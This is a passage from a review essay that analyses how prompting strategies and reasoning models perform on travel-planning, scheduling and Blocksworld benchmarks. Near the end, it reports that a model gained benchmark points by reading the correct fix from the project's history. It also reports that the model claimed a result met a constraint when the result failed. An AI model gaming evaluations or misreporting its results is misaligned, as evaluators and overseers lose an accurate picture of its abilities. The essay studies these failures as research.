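Other experiments have found that language models do plan ahead to some extent. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of similar planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that models also keep information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task.

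Models' ability to plan ahead has limits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were aiming for changed the last word of the line, but it found little sign that the models adjusted the preceding words to lead up to the new rhyme. Finding a rhyme a few words ahead is also far easier than fitting a week of purchases into a budget.

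#### A narrower version of the explanation

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how an agent chooses each step. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links through a network of facts. When the agent picked the link that looked best at each step, it often fell into traps, links that looked promising but led away from the answer. The flight in the dog trip is this kind of trap. The agent fell into traps much less often when it simulated a few steps ahead before choosing. When they forced the first step to be correct, the methods did about equally well, and when they forced the agent into a trap, all of the methods failed.

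Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only a score for the next step can do arbitrarily badly on some problems where looking one step ahead would find the best solution. The proof applies to language models only if they reason this way. They treat chain-of-thought as a method of this kind, but a model can write about later consequences before it chooses, as in the reasoning that rules out the flight because no room would be affordable. The agent planning the San Diego trip had information about the consequences and still didn't reconsider its most expensive choices.

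*Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the TravelPlanner team, offers a different account. The team blanked out parts of the prompt and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's plan. With the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, removing details such as the price of a chosen item usually made little difference, although cuisine mattered more. The user's request also had less influence on the later days of a plan. This suggests that the models made little use of the constraints, which would explain why they broke house rules as well as budgets. But it doesn't explain why they neglected the constraints.

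#### Better results from models that write the same way

Later results are hard to reconcile with the original explanation. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, passed 40% of the test requests in the sole-planning mode, and their specially trained Qwen3-8B passed 82.7%, even though both models write one token at a time. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that a model has to draft and revise before it writes the final plan, because both models do so.

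A result from the follow-up counts against even that. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the 45 solved requests in the training set to write plans directly, without reasoning first. Its final pass rate on the validation requests rose from 7.8% to 25.0%, and the share of its plans that met all eight commonsense constraints rose from 31.1% to 68.9%. Those eight include the minimum stay, so at least 68.9% of the plans met it, compared with about a third of GPT-4 Turbo's plans on the test requests. Training on 45 examples was therefore enough for a model to meet one of the two supposedly global constraints in most of its plans without drafting. The share of plans that met all the user's needs, including the budget, rose much less, from 31.1% to 39.4%.

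## Later comparisons of the strategies on planning tasks

In the 2024 TravelPlanner comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced at most seven valid plans in 1,000 with any strategy, so it was unclear whether the strategies would differ more with a stronger model. Later studies have tested newer models on the same benchmark and others.

### What TravelEval tested

In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared direct prompting, chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion on 1,150 requests for trips of two to seven days between ten Chinese cities. Easy requests include only basics such as the dates, the number of travellers and the budget. Medium requests add one or two kinds of preference, and hard requests add three or four, including something to avoid.

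Of the seven models tested, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3-8B ran with all four strategies. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran only with direct prompting and chain-of-thought, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ran only with direct prompting.

Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that the more elaborate strategies bring no consistent improvement. They base this on TravelEval's 22 metrics, many of which rate qualities of a trip such as the variety of attractions or the share of the day spent visiting them. No metric counts the plans that meet every requirement, as a final pass rate would.

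The strategies also differed from the original versions. The prompts told the model that it had a complete database of the destination but didn't include one, so it had to estimate prices and opening hours from memory. In the ReAct version, the model wrote its own observations, which the prompt described as a solution or an estimate of the data. An agent planning the dog trip this way could write that hotel A has no minimum stay, and no outside data would contradict it. Reflexion added a prompt for the model to criticise its own plan, with no outside evaluator. These versions are closer to long chain-of-thought and self-critique than to the methods of 2022 and 2023.

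### Cheaper plans that missed other requests

The share of plans within the budget did depend on the strategy.

| Plans within budget | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.0% | 32.0% | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9% | 28.8% | 47.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 24.1% | 41.3% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.8% | 31.0% | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 46.1% | – | – |
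| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3% | – | – | – |

For five of the six models tested with more than one strategy, every alternative beat direct prompting by at least 10 points. With more than 1,000 requests, these gaps are too large to be chance. Self-critique contributed little to them, since Reflexion scored within a point of ReAct for three models and 10 points lower for Qwen3-8B.

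Part of the gain may come from the wording of the prompts. The last of the four steps in the chain-of-thought prompt was to estimate the costs and make sure they fitted the budget, and the direct prompt had no such instruction. But compliance also rose with the ReAct instructions, which didn't mention the budget.

Most budgets were achievable, since a conventional program that gave up preferences when money ran short kept 92% of its plans within budget. The language models also seem to have given up preferences to save money. For all four models tested with every strategy, Reflexion's plans cost less on average than those from direct prompting and spent less on meals. They also matched the traveller's preferences less often in most cases.

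| Direct → Reflexion | Preferred type of accommodation | Preferred cuisine | Attractions not in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.7% → 15.9% | 60.7% → 55.8% | 3.9% → 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.8% → 45.4% | 83.5% → 70.0% | 4.4% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.2% → 37.1% | 69.4% → 66.5% | 4.5% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% → 28.6% | 60.0% → 58.3% | 2.5% → 2.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo with Reflexion showed a similar trade-off on TravelPlanner. TravelEval reports no joint pass rate, so readers cannot tell whether the number of acceptable trips rose or fell.

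Chen, Hu and colleagues also tried an agent with tools, Claude Code, on a sample of about 250 requests. It invented no attractions, and 57.0% of its plans stayed within budget, compared with 46.1% for chain-of-thought and 31.1% for direct prompting. Chain-of-thought is the fairer comparison, although the agent used a slightly newer model than the Claude in the table. Accommodation in the agent's plans cost an average of only 159 yuan per trip, a tenth of the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with direct prompting. That is so low for trips of up to a week that the agent may have recorded some costs incorrectly.

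### Invented attractions and "cognitive overload"

TravelEval includes 50 groups of three requests that are identical except for the traveller's preferences. When GPT-4o mini used ReAct, 2.0% of the attractions in its plans for the easy requests were missing from the database. The share rose to 17.9% when the first preferences were added, then fell to 10.4% on the hard requests. With Reflexion, the shares were 2.4%, 18.5% and 13.5%. For GPT-5-chat with direct prompting, they were 1.3%, 1.4% and 4.0%.

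Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to "cognitive overload". In their explanation, the written reasoning gets longer as constraints accumulate, which clutters the context and leads the model to invent things.

Their design can't establish this because the breakdown by difficulty covers GPT-4o mini only with ReAct and Reflexion, and GPT-5-chat and Qwen3-8B only with direct prompting. The difference could therefore come from the model rather than the prompting strategy. The share of invented attractions was also lower on the hardest requests, where overload should have been worst.

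The results for all 1,150 requests offer mixed support. GPT-4o mini invented more attractions with ReAct and Reflexion than with direct prompting, but Qwen3-8B, a small model that should be easy to overload, invented slightly fewer. A better test would use the same model and requests and vary only the amount of text between the request and the plan.

Two cases show other ways extra reasoning can fail. In one, Reflexion correctly identified a timing error, but both days in the final plan still ended between 1:00 and 1:30 in the morning. In the other, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought left out days 4 to 6 of a seven-day trip and reported a total cost of exactly 4,200 yuan, the full budget. With direct prompting, the same model planned all seven days for 4,130 yuan. Chen, Hu and colleagues don't report how common such failures were.

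### Baselines from researchers with a rival method

Other results come from papers that used the strategies as baselines for a new planner. *LRPLAN* (Karthikeyan, Dehlan and colleagues) combines ordinary language models with models trained to reason. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plans transport, accommodation, meals and attractions in parallel and then reconciles the parts. *REPROMPT* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) rewrites an agent's prompt automatically. Of the four strategies, it used only Reflexion as a baseline.

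All of the figures below are final pass rates on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, so one plan is worth 0.6 points.

| Study | Model | Mode | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karthikeyan and colleagues | GPT-4o | No tools | 3.9% | 7.8% | – | – |
| Karthikeyan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | No tools | 4.4% | 2.2% | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Not stated | Sole-planning | 0.6% | 0% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
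| Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated | 1.7% | 1.1% | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Not stated | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Not stated | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Chen, Koenig and Dilkina | GPT-4 Turbo | Sole-planning | – | – | – | 2.8% |

Chain-of-thought doubled GPT-4o's rate (from 7 plans to 14) and halved DeepSeek-V3's (from 8 to 4), but either change could be chance. The scores for individual constraints are more informative. Chain-of-thought lowered the share of the user's needs that DeepSeek-V3 met from 44.8% to 16.2%, and raised GPT-4o's share slightly, from 41.7% to 45.7%.

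Karthikeyan and colleagues also tested ExpeL, a method that draws general lessons from Reflexion runs on training requests and gives them to a ReAct agent. It reached 10.0% with GPT-4o and 4.4% with DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek-V3 did no better with ExpeL than with direct prompting.

ReAct's best result comes from the four-way comparison by Yuan and colleagues, where it produced 12 valid plans (6.7%) and direct prompting produced one. That gap is too large to be chance, but direct prompting did suspiciously badly, meeting only 2.6% of the user's needs. The paper doesn't name the model used in the comparison, but the other methods' scores in the same table match its results for DeepSeek-V3. In tests by Karthikeyan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 met 44.8% of the user's needs with direct prompting. If Yuan and colleagues used the same model, ReAct's 6.7% was only slightly better than the 4.4% that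 a stronger direct baseline achieved.

The prompts may explain why the direct-prompting baseline was weak. Yuan and colleagues list 768 input tokens for direct prompting and 4,562 for chain-of-thought. The two prompts evidently contained different material, and 768 tokens is very little space for a week of flights, hotels and restaurants. A model without those details would have to make them up, and TravelPlanner gives plans with invented details no credit for meeting the user's needs.

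Reflexion with GPT-4 Turbo produced five valid plans (2.8%), close to the six in the original TravelPlanner experiment. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina then improved the prompt using records of earlier attempts. The first round added only advice about the budget and did not change the final pass rate. After five rounds, the agent delivered a plan for 99% of requests, up from 77%, and met 80% of the commonsense constraints, up from 56%, but only seven plans were valid. It still assigned flight numbers to the wrong journeys, an error that its reflections rarely mentioned.

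*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports running both chain-of-thought and ReAct with GPT-4o, but its tables have only one baseline. The baseline's final pass rate is 25% in the first table, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The change from 25% to 20% is hard to explain, because every other baseline score that appears in both of the first two tables is the same. The paper doesn't give the mode or the number of requests for these tables, so the figures can't help to compare the strategies.

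All of these researchers were promoting their own methods, so they had more reason to tune those than the baselines. GPT-4o with direct prompting passed 3.9% of the validation requests in the tests by Karthikeyan and colleagues, 7.8% in the follow-up by the TravelPlanner team and 8.3% in one of the studies of external critics. Differences in set-up therefore changed the pass rate by as much as chain-of-thought appeared to.

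### Acting with and without thoughts

Yuan and colleagues also compared ReAct with an act-only agent on ChinaTravel, a benchmark for planning trips in China. This comparison isolates the effect of ReAct's thoughts. ChinaTravel has easy and medium requests, and a third set labelled "human".

| ChinaTravel | All user's needs met, act-only | All user's needs met, ReAct | Final pass rate, act-only | Final pass rate, ReAct |
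|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31.7% | 49.0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 45.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Human | 25.8% | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |

ReAct's thoughts helped the agent meet the user's needs at every difficulty level, but almost none of the plans also met all the commonsense constraints, so ReAct added hardly any usable plans. On the easy requests, the share of individual commonsense constraints that the agent met fell from 65.4% to 57.7% with ReAct.

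The task was feasible, since a system that combines a language model with a symbolic solver passed 61.7% of the easy requests, 66.0% of the medium ones and 41.6% of the human set.

### Constraints that arrive during the conversation

The benchmarks discussed so far give the planner every requirement at the start, but a traveller may add one, such as bringing a dog, only after seeing a first plan. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 120 TravelPlanner requests. Each request was presented either all at once or over two or three turns, and the model wrote a new plan after each turn. The paper didn't compare prompting strategies, but its results show the difficulties a strategy would have to handle.

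| Plans within budget | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints at once | 52% | 44% |
| Two turns, budget last | 63% | 67% |
| Two turns, another constraint last | 47% | 45% |
| Three turns, budget last | 62% | 56% |
| Three turns, budget second | 54% | 52% |

Both models kept to the budget more often when it was the last constraint given. When another constraint came last, plans that had been within budget often went over it, more often than over-budget plans came within it. The budget was still in the prompt, which included all the earlier turns.

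The budget may have done better when it came last because a new room rule can change the cost, whereas a new budget needn't affect the room. Suppose the traveller mentions the dog first, and the model proposes flying and hotel B for $740. If the traveller then sets a $600 budget, the model can switch to driving and keep the hotel. If the budget comes first, the model might propose driving and hotel C for $500. When the traveller then mentions the dog, the model has to change the hotel and check the total again. A simple preference for the latest instruction seems less likely, because the other constraints did about equally well in either order in the two-turn tests, at 62% or 63%.

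Some of the improvement over giving all the constraints at once may also come from the extra draft, because a model that receives the budget in a second turn can revise a plan it has already written.

Oh, Kim and Oh then set up 134 conversations in which a new preference conflicted with the budget. For example, the traveller might ask to eat at a certain kind of restaurant at least twice "if possible", when doing so would exceed the budget. GPT-4o broke the budget to satisfy the preference in 59.0% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. In those cases, the models treated a soft constraint as more important than a hard one. An agent that reflects on its plan would therefore need to check both whether the plan meets the requirements and which of them are optional.

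### A scheduling task

Most direct comparisons of the strategies on planning tasks concern travel, but Karthikeyan and colleagues compare them on TimeArena-Static, a collection of scheduling problems set in a household, a kitchen and a laboratory. The model receives a list of actions with their durations and has to schedule one to three tasks. Some actions cannot start until others are finished, and only some leave the agent free to do something else while they run.

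| Schedules that completed every task, out of 63 | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.8% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3% | 17.5% | 31.7% |

On this task, chain-of-thought hurt GPT-4o and slightly helped DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of its effects on TravelPlanner. GPT-4o fell from 15 schedules to 6. Chain-of-thought also made it break one of the task's main constraints more often: it started an action while still busy with another 95 times, up from 50. DeepSeek-V3 made this error less often with chain-of-thought, 80 times instead of 109.

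The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 63 problems. But the reversal makes it less likely that the TravelPlanner results arose because GPT-4o generally benefits from chain-of-thought and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't. Karthikeyan and colleagues didn't run ReAct or Reflexion separately on the scheduling problems.

### Where the studies agree and why they differ

In the TravelPlanner results tabulated above, the highest final pass rate for any of the four strategies was 7.8%. Models trained to reason did only a little better in tests by Karthikeyan and colleagues. With direct prompting, o3-mini passed 8.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-R1 passed 11.1%. As in 2024, most plans failed whichever strategy the model used. Strategies sometimes improved compliance with particular constraints, such as budgets in TravelEval and the user's needs in ChinaTravel, but the plans usually failed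 for other reasons.

The studies disagree about which strategy is best, perhaps largely because the agents had access to different information. In TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode, only the original ReAct and Reflexion agents had a cost tool, so a gain for ReAct there could come from the tool. In TravelEval, no strategy could look anything up, so a gain for ReAct has to come from the prompt or the extra text.

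None of these studies gave direct prompting as many drafts or tokens as ReAct and Reflexion had. The budget gains in TravelEval might therefore have been just as large if the model had simply written several plans and kept the cheapest.

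## Models trained to reason before they answer

Chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion use prompts to make a model reason. Since late 2024, AI companies have also trained models to reason at length without such prompts. These reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer or call a tool. Many have a setting that turns the reasoning off or controls how much the model reasons.

### How training builds the reasoning in

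The usual training method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to copy. In some attempts, the model happens to recheck a sum or abandon an approach that isn't working. If those attempts reach the right answer more often, the model learns to check and backtrack more.

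Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, used a version of this method called group relative policy optimisation to train small models on power-grid problems. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and training compares each response's score with the group's average:

Advantage of a response = its score − the average score of its group

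Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and responses with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model answers the request for the dog trip six times and proposes each of the six plans once. If a valid plan scores 1 and any other plan scores 0, the average is 0.17. Driving to hotel B has an advantage of +0.83, and each other plan has −0.17. If the score is the share of constraints met, the average is 0.61. Driving to hotel B has an advantage of +0.39, and the three plans that break a single rule have +0.06, so training would make those invalid plans slightly more likely too. The 0-or-1 score avoids this problem, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every plan fails, because all the advantages are zero.

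Bernier and colleagues based the training reward on the share of constraints met, plus a bonus for a readable format. Some constraints limit one component of the grid at a time, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model met these at least 98% of the time even before the extra training. Another constraint requires the power at every junction to balance, which depends on the rest of the network. The training brought modest gains on some grids, but on the smallest one, the share of balanced junctions fell from 7.5% to 6.3%.

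Without the extra training, open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters met 55% to 60% of all constraints, about the same as ordinary models of similar size. Balance constraints make up about 40% of the total, so a model can score 60% by meeting only the easy constraints, without producing any workable solutions.

A chain-of-thought prompt changes only the context, so it can draw out only the kinds of reasoning that the weights already make likely. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a model can learn to backtrack even when the prompt doesn't mention it. But training rewards only what the program checks, so rewarding correct mathematics does not directly train a model to respect a word limit. This may be part of why reasoning models followed so few formatting rules in the 2025 tests by Fu and colleagues.

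### What the baseline now includes

A reasoning model reasons even when prompted directly, so the closest equivalent to the 2022 comparison is to run the same model with thinking off and then on.

Function calling now gives baseline agents ReAct's loop, and a reasoning model can think between tool calls by default. Turning that thinking off is therefore similar to removing the thoughts from ReAct, although the model may still write comments between calls.

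Training a model to reason overlaps less with Reflexion. The model can learn to check its work during an attempt, but training can't supply an outside evaluator's feedback on what went wrong in that attempt.

### The same planner with thinking off and on

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in both modes, all as agents that could make up to 400 tool calls per task. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in both Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks.

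A travel plan has to schedule each day to the minute. It passes only if it meets all the user's requirements and satisfies 21 practical checks, such as those for opening hours and overlapping activities. In the shopping tasks, the agent has to find the one correct set of products, and a coupon can make a cart with a more expensive item cheaper overall. Programs score both kinds of task. The figures below are averages over four runs.

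| Fully correct, thinking off → on | Travel | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% → 35.0% | 8.6% → 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% → 22.7% | 45.8% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% → 13.8% | 24.7% → 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1% → 7.6% | 33.3% → 43.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% → 2.7% | 5.9% → 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% → 0.7% | 10.6% → 42.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0% → 0.4% | 14.2% → 27.5% |
| Seed 1.8 (minimal → high) | 0% → 0% | 22.5% → 40.8% |
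| Qwen-Plus | 0% → 0% | 15.0% → 34.1% |

Thinking raised the shopping scores of eight of the nine models by 10 to 46 points. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which had by far the best score without thinking. In travel planning, thinking helped four models substantially, but the other five still produced almost no valid plans.

GPT-5.2's results in travel planning show how better compliance with individual constraints can greatly raise the final rate. The practical checks fall into eight groups. Thinking raised the average share of groups in which a plan passed every check from 54.3% to 88.5%, and the share of plans that met all the user's requirements from 29.9% to 83.3%. If failures were independent, these gains would raise the final rate from 0.2% (0.543⁸ × 0.299) to 31% (0.885⁸ × 0.833). The actual rate rose from 0.4% to 35.0%.

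Thinking can also reduce the number of actions an agent takes. On the travel tasks, it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average number of tool calls from 79.5 to 72.9 and its average number of turns from 16.9 to 12.5. These counts don't include the computation used for thinking.

The remaining failures still mostly involved choices that had to fit together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on. In 80 travel plans, they found 101 problems of this kind, such as overlapping activities. They also found 86 conflicts with facts the user hadn't mentioned, such as booking four seats on a flight with only two left. In other cases, the agent looked up a price correctly and then wrote a different one in the plan.

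### How often reasoning models meet every constraint

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a travel benchmark, gave 15 agents 533 solvable requests and 267 impossible ones. A program checked each plan against a database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. The best model, GPT-5.6, met every requirement on 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent did so on 6.6%.

| Share of applicable tasks | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking |
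|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, unstated needs, cities and budget all met | 50.7% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| Nothing invented | 94.9% | 92.9% | 86.9% |
| Places open and reachable in time | 86.3% | 44.8% | 26.5% |
| Every requirement met | 46.2% | 17.1% | 6.6% |
| Impossible request refused for the right reason | 97.0% | 93.6% | 87.3% |

Most of GPT-5.6's failures came from unstated needs. A request may mention that the traveller is disabled or has children, and the agent has to infer which facilities the hotel and other bookings should offer. For the dog trip, the traveller would mention the dog but never ask for a hotel that accepts pets. GPT-5.6 failed this requirement on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. The next most common failure, leaving too little time to get from one place to another, affected 13.3%. The 46.2% therefore reflects the ability to guess what a traveller wants as much as the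 ability to satisfy several known constraints at once.

GPT-5.6 also seems to handle budgets well. A third of the impossible requests (89) had a budget below the trip's lowest possible cost. GPT-5.6 made only about eight errors on all the impossible requests, so it must have correctly identified at least 81 of those 89, although some of the budgets may have been obviously too low.

The agents could make only 15 tool calls, far fewer than the roughly 224 that GPT-5.2 made per travel task in DeepPlanning. Qi and colleagues argue that any lost points are due to the agent and not the scoring, because every task has a reference answer with a perfect score. But the reference answers don't include a record of tool calls, so they don't show that an agent could find all the necessary information in 15 calls.

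#### Problems without tools or feedback

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems of ten kinds. The models had all the information they needed but no solver and no second attempt, and a program checked every constraint. GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint on 65.0% of the problems, GPT-5.2 on 64.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini on 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 49.0% and Gemini 3 Pro on 44.5%.

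The kind of problem mattered more than the model. On average, the models met every constraint in 85.0% of problems about where to open facilities, but only 26.7% of problems about packing items into bins and 8.3% of project-scheduling problems. In crew assignment, which divides workers' hours among tasks, only one of the 120 answers was valid. Tso and colleagues explain that each constraint in these problems is easy to meet alone, but that the rules on coverage, workload and qualifications interact closely.

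Valid answers averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value, depending on the model, so the models had more trouble finding a workable solution than improving one. The systematic errors included misunderstanding how durations work, so some failures may have come from misreading the rules, and more search wouldn't correct that kind of error.

ConstraintBench has no condition with reasoning turned off, so it can't measure how much reasoning contributes to these models' scores. It also excludes the tools that a planning agent would normally have. The gains from solver access in MathConstraint suggest that scores would be higher with such tools. In DecompGym, GPT-6 Astra passed all 81 constraint problems by writing programs. The GPT-6 models came out after both TREK and ConstraintBench.

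### Blocksworld two years later

In the 2024 Blocksworld tests, chain-of-thought prompts stopped helping GPT-4 when problems had more than a handful of blocks, while a conventional planner solved every problem. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on much larger problems. The prompt contained only the formal rules, one solved example and the new problem.

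In one set of problems, the model had to collect a target block from each of many towers of five to eight blocks and stack the target blocks in a given order. Gemini produced the shortest possible plan for problems with more than 100 target blocks, which involved at least 500 blocks in total. LAMA, a conventional planner designed to find workable plans quickly, either failed or produced increasingly long plans beyond about 25 target blocks.

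The comparison with LAMA depends partly on its time limit of 60 seconds per problem. These problems also have a simple solution, which is to uncover each target block in turn and add it to the new stack. The first target block is already on the table, and each move of a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has a known length:

Fewest actions = 2 × blocks on top of target blocks + 2 × (target blocks − 1)

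A short program written for this kind of problem could solve it at any size. The result shows that a reasoning model can now carry out a long procedure without losing track, which the models of 2024 could not do even when the prompt described the procedure. It is weaker evidence about trip planning, where a model may have to undo a choice that looked right at first.

Gemini's plans were less efficient when each tower contained two target blocks, so that the simple procedure no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved roughly 58% of the problems, about as many as before, but its valid plans took about 25% to 35% more actions than necessary. The paper reports that Gemini found the shortest possible plan for 21% of the original problems, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans stayed close to the minimum length.

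Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues also disguised the problems as abstract operations on a graph. Gemini still found shortest plans, although it began to fail at around 90 target blocks and failed consistently after 150. In 2024, GPT-4 solved only 4% of disguised Blocksworld problems. The progress since then can't all be credited to training for reasoning, because Gemini 3 Pro differs from GPT-4 in many other ways.

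### Raising the effort of the same model

Turning thinking on brought large gains in DeepPlanning. The evidence is more mixed on whether further reasoning keeps helping.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested three Claude models with reasoning off and on, and o4-mini at low and high effort, on benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher reasoning setting was no more accurate than the lower one. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Albayaydh and colleagues repeat the claim, but the 21 comparisons include ties, in which accuracy did not fall.

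The result is stronger evidence that extra reasoning had no reliable benefit than that it did harm. If each comparison were a coin toss, the higher setting would do worse in 21 or more of them about one time in five. The higher setting also allowed the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a quarter of the maximum response length in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

By contrast, more reasoning effort helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in the newer *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where an agent has to complete five tasks in a row using tools. The share of episodes in which it completed all five rose from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. Each setting had only 20 episodes, but these gains are too large to be chance. The number of tokens Gemini used per solved task hardly changed.

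Gains may also level off. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle-physics analysis, scoring it against an expert's result. At low effort, no session scored above 11%. The average was 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. With three sessions per setting, the differences between medium, high and maximum could easily be due to chance. Maximum effort cost $69 per session on average, about twice as much as medium.

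#### Tasks gained, tasks lost and money spent

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, varying only the effort setting. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from its second-highest setting to its highest on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it gained five tasks and lost eight. Each task ran only once per setting, and in a check with repeated runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The reversals therefore don't show that extra reasoning makes particular tasks harder.

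The extra cost of reasoning is clearer. On software-repair tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. But turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the agent called the model 21.5 times on average with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 times at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

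At higher effort, the agents checked their work more often, both when they succeeded and when they failed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting reported that its result met a numerical constraint, but the result failed the external test, which the low-effort attempt passed. A reasoning model can therefore still approve an invalid answer when it checks its own work, as earlier models could when they critiqued theirs.

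In one software benchmark, some gains from higher effort also came from reading the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

### Conclusions drawn from different models

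Other claims about reasoning rest on comparisons between models that differ in more than their reasoning.

In *VeriTrip*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had agents plan trips using a fixed collection of web pages and photos. They conclude that thinking models concentrate on checking facts and neglect global constraints. The evidence is a drop in scores for meeting the traveller's preferences from simple to complex requests, which averaged about 28 points for the three thinking models and 17 for the eight others.

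But the preferences in VeriTrip are soft constraints. The pass rate for hard constraints fell much less, by about 6 points for the thinking models and 5 for the others. The hard-constraint checks were also lenient, since the paper's example of a budget check lets a plan cost 50% more than the budget. On complex requests, the thinking models got 45% to 53% of the factual details right, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking. These results don't support the claim that thinking makes models neglect hard constraints. A better test would run Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking.

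In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. Their agents had to learn the preferences of several simulated travellers and plan a trip for the whole group. The instruction-following versions of two Qwen3 models often repeated the same search until the run ended, a failure also seen in early ReAct agents. The thinking versions delivered a plan almost every time. Because the two versions of each model are closely related, comparing them gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models.

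In the paper's results, repeated tool calls ended 13% to 27% of runs by Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max, which both ran with reasoning on. This contradicts the paper's claim that such loops occur only in models without explicit reasoning.

The thinking version of Qwen3-4B delivered a plan every time, but none of its plans passed all nine checks of whether the trip was physically possible. The instruction-following version delivered a plan 89% of the time, and only 1% of its plans passed. The thinking version made about 3 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 for the instruction-following version. Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest rate of valid plans, 12%, even though it often got stuck in loops.

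TREK's evidence against reasoning comes from a single pair of models. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 6.6% and Kimi-K2.5 scored 17.1%. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these are different versions of the model, so the gap may have nothing to do with reasoning. The nine DeepPlanning pairs are much stronger evidence about planning, because they compare modes of the same model or closely matched versions.

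### Adding prompts and retries to a reasoning model

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that asking a reasoning model to think step by step made it take longer and improved its answers very little. In tests by Fu and colleagues, repeating the constraints just before the answer improved compliance more, but the models produced fewer correct solutions.

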